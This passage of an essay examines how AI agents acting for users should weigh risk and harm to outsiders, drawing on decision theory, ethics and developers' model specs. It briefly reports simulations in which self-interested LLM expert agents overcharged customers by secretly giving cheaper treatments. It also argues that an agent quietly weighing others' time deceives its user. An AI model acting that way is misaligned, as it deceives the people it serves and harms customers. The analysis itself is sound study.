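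An exclusion protects the insurer that adopts it, but if most insurers adopt one together, they can leave a whole economy without cover. Trout and colleagues point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers abruptly stopped covering terrorism. Major construction projects stalled and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in. They warn that, in the worst case, an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers, investors and customers all pulled back at once. A business without insurance may also be unable to compensate people harmed by its agent.

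## Should a designer judge one choice at a time or all of them together?

In a falling market, each cautious sale can set off the next one. Cautious agents can also do worse in total when their choices don't affect each other, because many agents make the same careful choice. Whether a designer should care about that total depends partly on whom each agent acts for.

An artificial agent makes decisions on people's behalf, but it is often unclear which people. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent may be a proxy for its individual user, such as the owner of a self-driving car or a local authority that runs a rescue service. Or it may be a proxy for those who control many agents, such as the company that designs them or a regulator. A proxy for the user should choose as a thoughtful user would in that one situation, while a proxy for the designer should follow a rule that works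 well over thousands of situations.

These two aims often lead to the same design. When users' choices affect one another, as with ethics settings in cars, the users themselves may prefer a common rule. Thoma argues that even when the choices don't affect one another, the right answer for one need not be the right answer for a thousand if they involve risk.

### One rescue or a hundred

Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will save one person for certain. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The risky rescue saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre would choose it.

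Many people would choose the sure rescue, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. These people must dislike the risk itself, since the third life saved is worth as much as the first. By contrast, someone might take a sure 40 over a gamble because extra money is worth less to her.

Now suppose a designer has to set one rule for 100 such cases, whose outcomes are independent. The cautious rule saves exactly 100 people. The risk-neutral rule saves 150 on average and will almost certainly save more than the cautious rule. It saves fewer only if 33 or fewer of the 100 attempts succeed. Thoma puts the chance of that below 0.5%, and an exact calculation gives about 0.04%.

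This loss arises without any interaction between users. One centre's caution does not lengthen another's queue or raise its prices. Every centre can defend its own decision, and people can see the loss only by adding up the results from all the centres.

Thoma's other main case involves a self-driving car on a British dual carriageway. Someone is stumbling at the side of the road ahead, and a car carrying two people is coming up behind in the next lane.

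| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal accident | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 2 |
| Expected deaths in one case | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 cases | 300 | 200 |

A cautious driver might stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. But over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane would almost certainly cause at least 250 deaths, with only about a 0.14% chance of fewer (Thoma puts this chance below 0.1%). Changing lanes has about a 0.7% chance of causing more than 250.

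The person inside the self-driving car is safe either way. If the owner's attitude to risk sets the rule, her caution doesn't protect her, and the extra 100 deaths are all among other people. Her attitude still harms others, even though she isn't exporting risk in the strict sense, because her own risk stays the same.

### When repetition does not help

Thoma also considers a rescue with only a 34% chance of saving three people. A risk-neutral centre would still attempt it, because it saves 1.02 people on average. But over 100 such cases, the risk-neutral rule has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the cautious one. Bringing that chance below 1% would take roughly 27,000 independent cases. How much repetition helps therefore depends on both the number of cases and how much better the risky option is on average.

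It also depends on the cases being independent, as Thoma assumes. If one shared error decides all 100 of the original rescues, the risk-neutral rule saves either 300 people or nobody, with equal chances, which is the original gamble made 100 times larger. Zhao likewise says in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that someone who would refuse a bet for money once would also refuse 100 copies of it if a single coin toss settled them all. Weaker correlations matter too, for the same reason that they limit what an insurer gains from a bigger pool. With a correlation of 0.05 between rescues, the chance of doing worse than the cautious rule would never fall much below 7%, however many cases there were.

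The probabilities may also be wrong. Suppose every rescue centre uses the same model, which estimates a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 25%. The risk-neutral rule then saves about 75 people in 100 cases, compared with 100 under the cautious rule, and repetition makes the loss more certain. A designer whose agents all share a model may therefore have a reason for caution that an individual user lacks, because an error that leads one user to a single bad decision could be repeated for every user.

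### Samuelson's bet

Thoma's argument builds on a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson described in 1963. Samuelson offered a colleague a 50% chance of winning $200 and a 50% chance of losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Their total expected gain is $5,000, and he would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, as in the rescue case.

Samuelson showed that these preferences are hard to explain if people maximise expected utility. If the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series, he should refuse the series too. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) explains why. To refuse one bet, he must value each dollar he might win at most half as much as each dollar he might lose. If he would still refuse it when he was $200 richer, the value of a dollar must at least halve again. By the time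 he was $2,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth at most about 0.2% of a dollar he first stood to lose, so large winnings would mean almost nothing to him.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, summarises a theory, set out in her 2013 book, that would make the colleague rational. In it, people differ in how much weight they give to better and worse outcomes, as well as in how much they value each outcome. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one,

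value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person has r(p) = p. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of something better counts for only 25%. When a gamble has more than two outcomes, its value is the value of the worst outcome plus each improvement from one outcome to the next better one, with each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well.

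With r(p) = p², Samuelson's single bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the colleague refuses it, but a hundred of them together are worth more than $4,000 to him. One risky rescue is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, less than the one life that the team could save for certain, but 100 risky rescues are worth about 142 lives, more than the 100 sure ones. Someone with this attitude to risk would therefore refuse either gamble on its own but accept a hundred of them together.

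Samuelson's colleague had both preferences, so it made sense to ask whether they were consistent. Thoma points out that with AI agents, the user faces only the single choice and the designer faces only the whole series, so neither is inconsistent. The two also can't settle their disagreement with a rule that suits both. Ann and Ben, who both bought heavy cars, would each have been safer if both had kept light ones. But a risk-neutral rescue rule doesn't change the odds in any centre's case, so a cautious centre gets nothing in return for taking a gamble it dislikes.

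### Should users be risk-neutral too?

Some philosophers think that individuals should also judge their choices as part of a series. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* argues that people face risky choices throughout their lives, and that if they judge each one as part of the whole series, Buchak's theory gives almost the same advice as risk neutrality. Wilkinson (2021) replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that such arguments do not defeat theories that allow risk aversion.

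Zhao applies the idea to moral choices that a person may face only once. Almost everyone, however cautious, would prefer that all rescuers choose the option that saves the most people on average. A rescuer who plays safe therefore exempts herself from a rule she wants others to follow. If Zhao is right, the user and the designer should usually agree about rescues, and the moral proxy problem mostly disappears.

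A cautious rescuer could answer that she controls only her own decision and, whatever others do, still prefers to save one person for certain. Zhao replies that this fails to treat others as her equals, but admits that a conclusive answer would need more than one paper. Zhao also sets aside options that break moral rules against actively endangering people. Someone who thinks that changing lanes breaks such a rule could accept the argument about rescues and still stay in lane.

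Thoma notes that someone who makes the same sort of risky decision very often may have reason to be risk-neutral for her own sake. A trader who places hundreds of small, independent bets a year is in much the same position as the designer, but most drivers will rarely face a choice like the lane-changing case.

### The case for the user and the case for the designer

Reasonable people disagree about risk, as they do about ethics settings in cars, and this is one reason for an agent to follow its user's attitude to risk. Following the designer's attitude would also give companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Before self-driving cars, nobody could decide how 100,000 drivers would react to a person stumbling at the roadside.

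Users may also feel responsible for what their agents do. The owner of a car chooses to use it, may be in it during an accident, and then has to live with the memory. Thoma thinks it is a considerable burden to feel responsible for a choice that one neither controlled nor would have made.

The main argument for the designer's point of view is that designers make many choices at once. To build cautious agents for cautious users, they would have to ignore deaths they could predict almost with certainty. Thoma also cites an argument about luck by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Two owners may use identical cars in the same way, but only one meets a pedestrian at the wrong moment. It seems unfair to blame that owner alone, which is a reason to hold all the users together, or the company, responsible.

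Even if users and designers share responsibility, they would have to agree on whether to judge a single rescue or 100 rescues together before they could decide what the agent should do. Many designers may have taken a side without noticing. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines a rational agent as one that maximises the expected value of its performance measure. If that measure counts lives saved, the agent is risk-neutral about lives, which fits the designer's point of view. Decision-maker alignment, which copies one person's attitude to risk, starts from the user's point of view.

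The case for looking at totals is much weaker when each user bears the result of her own choice. Suppose 100 users can each choose between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. If they all gamble, they receive 5,000 in total on average instead of 4,000, but about 50 of them get nothing. The winners don't share their money with the losers, so each user faces the same gamble as she would alone. A designer who makes a cautious user take the gamble leaves her worse off by her own standards.

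People who may need rescuing are in a different position. Suppose someone is equally likely to be any of the four victims in Thoma's two accidents. The cautious rule gives her a 25% chance of being saved, and the risk-neutral rule gives her 37.5% (a 75% chance of being at the risky rescue, times a 50% chance that it succeeds). However cautious she is, she will want the higher chance of survival. The sure rescue therefore reflects the caution of the rescuer, who dreads saving nobody. This argument fails for people who can predict which victim they would be. Someone who lives alone on a remote farm and expects to be the single victim would prefer the cautious rule.

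There is a strong case for letting a user's attitude to risk decide gambles with her own money or health, and a much weaker case for letting it decide how many strangers die. Even where strangers are at risk, a designer could leave close calls to users. Over 100 cases in which the gamble has a 34% chance of success, the cautious rule saves 100 people, two fewer than the gamble would save on average. With a 50% chance, it saves 50 fewer. A rescue centre that let local authorities choose the safer option only when the options were nearly equal would respect some of their disagreement while saving only slightly fewer people on average. Thoma leaves the question open and thinks the right answer may vary with context.

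### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

A designer who takes the user's side still needs a default for users whose attitude to risk the agent doesn't know. Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for another person should follow that person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain if it is a spasm and mild pain if it is a pulled muscle. He might reasonably choose either for himself, but she thinks you should give him ice unless you know he would accept the risk. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, heat would be fine.

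Her reason is that we owe a stronger justification to people who end up badly off. If the heat causes him intense pain, saying that it might have brought relief is a poor excuse. A better answer would be that he thought the gamble worthwhile, but you can say that only if you know his attitude to risk.

Buchak treats attitudes to risk differently from ordinary tastes. If you are buying ice cream for a stranger and know that most people prefer chocolate, you have some reason to buy chocolate. But if most people would accept a risk and a sizeable minority would not, she thinks you should not take it on the stranger's behalf. On this view, an AI agent should start out more cautious than most of its users and become bolder as it learns about them, rather than defaulting to risk neutrality or the average human attitude.

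But her rule covers only what we owe the person we are choosing for. A health chatbot that followed it would send patients to hospital more often than most of them would choose, and other patients would wait longer.

Other philosophers dispute the rule from both sides. Luc Bovens thinks it can be reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, even when you know their attitude to risk, because you would be responsible for a bad result. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that a risky choice for someone else is sometimes permissible even if it is worse on average, and is easier to justify when all the options are bad. For example, a risky operation may be a patient's only chance of a minimally decent life.

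How people choose for others in practice does not settle the matter. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) cites a meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that people's choices for others bore little relation to what they predicted those others would choose. People chose more cautiously for others than for themselves in some situations and more boldly in different ones.

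Thoma thinks much depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, while another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years, a slightly lower expected loss of 1.8 years. She would choose the first, but her doctor picks the second, and she turns out to lose no years at all. If she cares about avoiding risk for its own sake, the doctor has still deprived her of something she valued. If she is cautious only because she wants a long life, she has everything she wanted, and the case for deferring to her is less clear. An agent that learns only from her choices could not tell which is true.

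### When two people's attitudes conflict with the total

Deferring to everyone's attitude to risk can produce a result that looks certain to be worse. Suppose that Lena is cautious, Max enjoys risk, and a coin toss decides what they receive under one of two plans:

| | Lena, heads | Max, heads | Lena, tails | Max, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Plan B | 49 | 99 | 49 | 0 |

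Lena prefers plan B because it gives her 49 for certain, while plan A gives her 100 or nothing on a coin toss. Max also prefers plan B, because he would rather have an even chance of 99 or nothing than a sure 50. But if the coin lands heads, plan A pays 100 and 50 while plan B pays 99 and 49. If it lands tails, plan A pays 50 and nothing while plan B pays 49 and nothing. Someone who looked only at the amounts, not at who received them, would choose plan A either way.

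Several philosophers, including Simon Blessenohl and Jacob Nebel, have published results about conflicts of this kind since 2020. Personal agents for Lena and Max would presumably agree on plan B. That seems to wrong no one, since Lena and Max both know the odds and the total falls by at most 2. A public body choosing for thousands of people would have more reason to worry about the total, especially if some had not agreed to the plan.

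The conflict between Lena and Max would not arise if the planner gave everyone the same attitude to risk. Buchak applies her cautious default to everyone in this way when she argues about how societies should share benefits. She asks what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they will be. Suppose one policy gives everyone a wellbeing of 4. Another gives a wellbeing of 1 to 20% of people, 4 to 50%, 6 to 29% and 7 to 1%, for an average of 4.01. Someone with r(p) = p² who had an equal chance of being anyone would value the unequal policy at only 3.10, and so would choose the equal one. In a talk, Buchak (2026) again argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to sharing benefits between people.

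Replacing people's real attitudes to risk with a default also has drawbacks. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* argues that when a policy's results are uncertain, Buchak's approach can recommend options that every rational individual would reject, as well as options that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) objects to Buchak's assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Tobey Scharding suggests using the population's average attitude to decide which public risks are acceptable. The designer of a rescue system could measure that average, but using it would still permit some risks that the most cautious people would refuse.

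## How much weight should a personal agent give to outsiders?

A designer who lets an agent follow its user's attitude to risk still has to decide what the agent may do at other people's expense. One way to express the decision is as a number, w, the weight that the agent gives to other people's losses. The agent acts if

principal's gain > w × cost to others

At w = 0 the agent ignores outsiders, and at w = 1 it counts their losses as heavily as its principal's.

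In the busy emergency department described earlier, one more visit took 60 minutes of the patient's own time and added 240 minutes to other patients' stays. If a minute of other patients' time counts w times as much as a minute of hers, she should go when the visit is worth more than 60 + 240w minutes to her.

Suppose staying home with a real emergency would be as bad for her as losing 6,000 minutes. If she is risk-neutral, a visit is worth 6,000 minutes times the chance of an emergency.

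| w | The visit must be worth more than | She should go if the chance of an emergency is above | False alarms per real emergency at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 1% | 99 |
| 0.25 | 120 minutes | 2% | 49 |
| 1 | 300 minutes | 5% | 19 |

A patient with clear signs of a heart attack should go at any of these weights, but the choice of w matters in doubtful cases. For a patient with a 3% chance of an emergency, the visit is worth 180 minutes, so an agent sends her at w = 0 or 0.25 and keeps her at home at w = 1.

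Her attitude to risk matters too. If she would give up as much as twice the expected loss to avoid a risk, the same visit is worth 360 minutes to her, and she goes even at w = 1. The rule therefore lets cautious people impose more on others than bold people may. That looks unfair if the agent measures the principal's risk by her own attitude and everyone else's by the average outcome, because some of the people waiting are cautious too.

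### Full loyalty within the law

Some professionals already work at close to w = 0. Henry Brougham, who defended Queen Caroline before the House of Lords in 1820, said that an advocate knows only one person in the world, his client. Trustees have a similar duty to act solely for the people whose money they manage. Neither advocates nor trustees may break the law for the people they serve.

The best argument for making agents fully loyal to their users is that users can trust them. A patient who suspects that her adviser is protecting the hospital's queue may exaggerate her symptoms or stop asking for advice. Full loyalty also keeps technology companies from deciding what a stranger's time is worth. Legislatures and courts can make that decision for everyone, and strangers can have loyal agents of their own.

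The philosopher David Luban criticised this defence of lawyers in the 1980s. One-sided loyalty is much easier to justify in a courtroom, where the other side has a lawyer too and a judge decides, than it is elsewhere. In the emergency department, for example, nobody represents the other eight patients. The law also leaves large gaps. It doesn't forbid needless trips to hospital, and it rarely makes a driver pay the full cost of the harm a heavy car does. Even lawyers don't owe complete loyalty, since the American Bar Association's model rules let them reveal a client's secret to prevent a reasonably certain death or serious injury.

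### Loyalty with fixed limits

An agent could instead serve its principal fully within fixed limits. For example, it might never lie to a triage nurse or raise a stranger's yearly risk of death by more than one in a million. Users can learn such limits in advance, and auditors can test whether the agent obeys them. The agent also doesn't have to weigh one person's safety against another person's time.

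However, a limit on the harm to each person still allows small harms to many people. Suppose an agent may not delay anyone by more than five minutes. It could not add 30 minutes to the stays of eight people, but it could add 48 seconds to the stays of 300, even though both total 240 minutes. The same limit would keep a patient with a heart attack at home on a busy night. A designer would have to add an exception for emergencies, and deciding what counts as an emergency would still mean weighing the patient's need against other people's delay.

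### A partial weight

Most people think they are allowed to favour themselves to some extent. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that morality lets each of us count our own interests several times as heavily as other people's. A person who counts her own losses four times as heavily as other people's gives theirs a weight of w = 0.25.

Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, objected that this permission, meant to excuse people from making large sacrifices for strangers, would also let them harm strangers for their own benefit. At w = 0.25, an agent may make a neighbour worse off by 100 to gain 26 for its principal. That might be tolerable when the harm is a longer wait, but it is much harder to accept when the agent's choice diverts a burglar next door. A partial weight therefore works better alongside fixed limits on deception and serious danger.

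There is also no argument for choosing 0.25 over 0.2 or 0.4. An agent that copies its user's attitude to risk could also copy how much she cares about other people. Some users would gladly stay at home to spare strangers a wait, but under this rule the most selfish users would impose the most on others.

### Equal weight for everyone

The simplest argument for w = 1 is that a minute of one person's time matters as much as a minute of anyone else's. A second argument is from self-interest. Most people will sometimes be the patient with a doubtful symptom and sometimes be one of the people waiting. If everyone is equally likely to be in each position, a risk-neutral person does best on average when all agents use w = 1. Ann and Ben had the same kind of reason to prefer that they both drive light cars. The self-interest argument is weaker for someone with a chronic illness, who is more often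 the patient.

One objection to giving outsiders equal weight (w = 1) is that the principal chose the agent to help her, and an agent that counts her as one person among many is hardly working for her. Such an agent would also have no reason to refuse to give 100 of her money to a stranger, because the transfer leaves the total unchanged. With any lower w, it would keep the money for her.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports simulations of markets in which four GPT-5.1 agents sold an expert service, such as medical treatment, to four GPT-5.1 customers. Each customer had a big or a small problem, with equal chances, and only the expert could tell which. Solving it was worth 10 to the customer. A thorough treatment cost the expert 6 and always worked, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. An expert could therefore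 give the cheap treatment and charge for the thorough one. A customer who did not go to an expert received 1.6.

The researchers gave the experts different goals. These were the shares of the possible gains from trade that the markets achieved over 16 rounds, averaged over four versions of the market:

| Experts' goal | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|
| Maximise their own payoff | 31% |
| None given | 46% |
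| Be fair between themselves and the customer | 83% |
| Maximise the combined payoff | 88% |

Self-interested experts tried to give the cheap treatment to almost every customer with a big problem. Customers kept coming back because prices had fallen, and they mostly ignored whether an expert had a reason to cheat. The experts' goals affected efficiency more than the market's rules did. Letting customers check which treatment they had received, or recognise an expert from an earlier round, sometimes helped and sometimes made things worse.

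Liability had a clearer effect. In single-round markets with no rules, customers avoided every kind of expert except those that maximised the combined payoff. When liability required experts to solve the problem, all customers took part, even if the experts were selfish. Selfish experts still overcharged, but this only moved money from customers to experts.

When customers could not check the treatment, four experts who maximised the combined payoff together lost about 60 over the 16 rounds, while their four customers gained about 405. These experts charged around 5 for a treatment that cost them 6. Fair-minded experts did better, each earning about 1.0 per round when customers could check the treatment, compared with 0.7 for selfish experts.

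So an agent that is considerate to customers can sometimes earn its principal more money. But all the experts in each simulated market had the same goal, so the results do not show whether a fair-minded expert would survive among selfish rivals. The customers could also refuse to buy, unlike the people in a queue.

### When does imposing a small risk need consent?

The weighted rule adds up losses, so eight delays of 30 minutes count as much as one delay of four hours. Many philosophers of risk object to this and ask what complaint each affected person could make.

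Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), starts from a right not to have other people expose us to danger. A strict version would forbid driving, so he allows exceptions. Roughly, a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. Drivers endanger one another, and each gains from being able to drive. An emergency department can work the same way, because someone who waits behind a false alarm today may arrive with one of her own next year. The exchange stops being fair when one party bears most of the risk, as a cyclist does when sharing the road with a heavy pickup. It would also stop being fair if agents coached their users to get an urgent label while patients without agents waited longer.

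John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) explains how imposing a risk can wrong someone who is never harmed, because it can reduce their autonomy by taking safe options away. If a stranger sets hidden traps in a field and you walk between them, you are unhurt, but you had fewer safe routes than you thought. On this view, a neighbour has a complaint about a device that diverts burglars to his house even in a year when no burglar comes.

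Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the act. They compare individual objections without adding them together. For a patient with a 4% chance of an emergency, the visit is worth 240 minutes, so going leaves her 180 minutes better off, while each of the other eight patients loses 30. Her objection to staying at home is six times as strong as any other patient's objection to her going, so a contractualist would probably let her go. An agent with w = 1 would keep her at home, because her gain of 180 minutes is less than the 240 minutes the others lose in total.

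Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people before or after the outcome is known. Suppose an automated driving style saves each of a million users ten hours a year but gives each of a million pedestrians an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. A pedestrian with 40 years left to live loses about 3.5 hours of life on average. Contractualists who compare prospects in advance, as Johann Frick recommended in 2015, may allow the driving style because each user gains more than any pedestrian loses. Those who look at the outcome forbid it because about ten people lose 40 years each so that others can save ten hours.

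Comparing outcomes also seems to rule out many ordinary activities, such as air travel, which will eventually kill somebody on the ground. Comparing prospects, however, can excuse almost certain deaths as long as nobody knows who will die.

Contractualists judge general principles rather than single acts, which helps with harms that build up. In the burglary example, no neighbour of the first house with window bars had much to complain about. But every household was worse off once they all had bars, so everybody has a reason to reject the principle that anyone may put them up. A designer could apply the same test to an agent by asking whether its principal would still be better off if everyone else's agent followed the same rule.

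These views agree on a good deal. Nobody needs to ask permission when people impose a small risk on one another at about the same rate and all gain from the practice. If some people impose the risk and others bear it, those who bear it have a claim to compensation, and money can often make up for a higher price or a lost hour. Money can't compensate someone who has died, so there is a strong case for requiring consent before an agent exposes a few people it could identify to serious danger. An agent can rarely ask strangers for consent, so it would often have to choose a different option.

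### Capping the harm

A designer can also cap the total harm an agent does while serving one person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, develop such a cap for a single model shared by many people who disagree about what it should do. They measure each person's welfare by how much better the model's choices suit that person than random choices would. They then look for the model with the highest total welfare among those that meet chosen conditions.

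One condition is a floor below which no individual's welfare may fall. A floor can leave everyone else worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. The floors protected everyone but lowered average welfare, and the loss came from protecting a small number of people who would otherwise have been below the floor.

Unlike a floor, which gives extra weight to people the model would harm, the cap reduces the relative weight of people whose wishes lower other people's welfare. For each person, the average welfare of everyone else must not fall more than a set amount, b, below a reference level, such as their welfare under the current model. If b is 0, accommodating one person may not make the rest worse off on average. If b is very large, the cap has no effect.

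This idea needs some adapting for a personal agent. Suppose an agent may add at most 600 minutes a year to other people's hospital stays, and its principal considers four visits, worth 500, 200, 90 and 70 minutes to her. Each would add 240 minutes to others' stays. The cap allows two visits, so the agent should save them for the two worth most to her. An agent with w = 0.25 would choose the same two.

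The two rules differ for a patient who has five real emergencies in a year, each worth thousands of minutes. Under the weighted rule she goes to hospital every time, while the cap stops her after the second visit, so it would need an exemption for emergencies. But the cap lets someone with no other visits that year make a trip that is barely worth her own time.

A cap on each agent doesn't cap the total either. If 1,000 people in a town each use their full 600 minutes, they lose an average of ten hours each to one another. The makers of separate personal agents can't easily check their combined effect on everybody, as the developer of one shared model can.

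Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a "public spirit" condition that resembles a partial weight. A person must accept a loss if

(1 − γ) × her loss ≤ γ × the gain to society

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that represents her public spirit. If the gain to society means the sum of other people's gains, this matches the weighted rule with w = γ/(1 − γ). A γ of 0.2 gives w = 0.25, and a γ of 0.5 gives w = 1. The researchers do not say who should choose such numbers, which they regard as a question of governance. They point out that ordinary training already distributes harm among people, but without making the choice visible.

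### What the agent can't see

An agent has to know roughly how much a choice harms other people before it can weigh that harm. On the quiet night in the earlier example, a third arrival each hour spent about 9 minutes in the department and delayed the other patients by about 2 minutes in total. At w = 1, the visit needs to be worth only about 11 minutes, compared with 300 on the busy night. An agent that wrongly assumes the night is busy could keep a worried patient at home to save other patients about 2 minutes.

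Insurance is harder still, because the agent would need to know how much thousands of strangers expect to claim and which of them would leave if the price rose. The agent can follow a ban on lying to the triage nurse without any of this information, which is a good reason to rely on fixed limits where they are suitable.

### Users who switch and restraint that changes nothing

An agent that considers outsiders protects nobody if its users abandon it. In surveys, people said they want their own self-driving car to put them first, and they may feel the same about other agents.

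Giving outsiders a lower weight could protect them better if a higher weight would drive more users to a more selfish rival. Suppose that 1,000 people use an agent, and that if they all stayed, it would prevent 20 needless hospital visits with w = 0.25 and 50 with w = 1. If 10% of users leave at the lower weight, it prevents 18 visits. If 70% leave at the higher weight, it prevents only 15. Nobody has measured how many users would leave.

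One agent's restraint may also achieve nothing. If 999 other depositors are withdrawing their savings, a depositor who leaves hers in the bank will lose them, and the bank will still fail. Her agent's restraint helps only if enough other agents also hold back.

In insurance, though, small effects add up, as they did for the neighbours of the barred house. If a customer who expects to claim 1,000 leaves a pool of a million people who claim 2,000 each on average, everyone else's premium rises by only about 0.001. Together, the others still pay 1,000 more, the same total as in a pool of a hundred.

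### Telling the user

Suppose an agent with w = 1 tells the patient with a 3% chance of an emergency that she doesn't need to go to hospital. She will take this as a judgement about her health, but the agent decided that her visit wasn't worth other people's time. If she had known, she might have gone, or asked someone else. By not disclosing the weight, the agent therefore deceives her, even if everything it says about her symptoms is true.

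It would also fit badly with OpenAI's stated policy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment called "No other objectives", which ties the model to the user's benefit, and argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does.

An honest agent could tell her that going is slightly better for her, that it would probably add several hours to other people's waits, and that the decision is hers. This would preserve her trust in its medical advice, but she may ignore the information about other people.

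*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often people follow an AI's suggestions. In the experiment, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips whose value differed between players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser proposed moves that the player could edit, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move itself, which the player could not veto. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

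Coaching had little effect. Only 30.5% of users changed an offer after the coach commented on it, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time. Users of the adviser edited 29.4% of the offers it drafted, and they lowered offers more often than they raised them. This advice was about the players' own profit, so a comment about the cost to strangers might have even less influence, although some people might care more about the strangers.

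The delegate seemed to help groups most. Groups without AI captured 53.7% of the possible gains in an earlier experiment, and access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, though the result is only suggestive after correcting for the testing of three kinds of help. Access to the adviser or the coach made no clear difference. Even so, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser in future and only 19% the delegate, often because they wanted to stay in control.

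The experiment also hints that loyal agents can help other people. In games where the delegate was available, players who made all their own offers captured 0.218 of the possible gains on average, 21.6% more than the 0.179 captured by players in the earlier experiment without AI. They also did slightly better than users of the delegate in the same games, who captured 0.201. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates made better offers, which left everyone with better trades to choose from.

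This could easily be chance, though, since the p-value was 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, and good bargainers may have preferred to play alone. In the adviser games, players accepted almost as many AI-drafted offers (158, compared with 160 in the delegate games), but those who made their own offers did no better than people without AI. The researchers conclude that self-selection explains at least part of the difference. Even a real benefit might not carry over to hospitals, because a trade needs the other side's agreement, unlike a place in a queue.

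### Should an agent tell a healthy person to stay in an overpriced pool?

Dora, the healthiest of the three insurance customers, was paying 2,000 for cover that was worth 1,400 to her. Leaving gained her 600 but cost Emil and Fay a total of 1,400. Under the weighted rule, where w is the weight given to outsiders, her agent should advise her to leave if 600 is more than 1,400w, or when w is below about 0.43. An agent with w = 0.25 would therefore tell her to leave, while one with w = 1 would tell her to stay.

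The case for keeping Dora in the pool is that the three of them lose 800 overall when she leaves. If everyone's agent follows the same advice as hers, she may also find no affordable pool when she is older and sicker.

The case against keeping Dora in the pool for other people's sake seems stronger. By leaving, she stops paying towards their bills, but she doesn't put them in danger, as she would if she sent a burglar next door. If her agent kept her in for their sake, it would be collecting a tax of 600 a year that no legislature had approved. The tax would depend on her health, not her income, so a poor healthy person could end up paying for a rich sick one. It would also fall only on people whose agents give weight to outsiders, and they could escape it by switching agents.

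An agent should therefore not advise Dora to stay for other people's benefit unless she has asked it to consider them. It should still check whether she has reasons of her own to stay, such as a stronger dislike of risk than it assumed.

### What the developers' rules say

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

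OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, but two of its other values cover outsiders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI had already asked models to control side effects in its *Model Spec* (2025).

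The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but doesn't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Its standards for professional conduct include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether it would fall only on people who have consented to it. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally respect the user's choice.

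Both companies therefore combine loyalty with fixed limits, and give some further weight to other people's losses without saying how much. This is enough to settle easy cases, so an agent that follows either document should refuse to coach a patient to lie to a triage nurse. But neither document sets a threshold for the honest patient with a 3% chance of an emergency, or specifies what Dora's agent should tell her.

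More examples could help if developers chose difficult ones. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model how to make hard decisions.

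## Which rules let agents stay loyal without harming others?

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to consider people besides the principal, but leave unclear cases to the model's judgement. Governments, hospitals and courts can instead change the prices and rules that agents face, so that the principal's best option does less harm to others.

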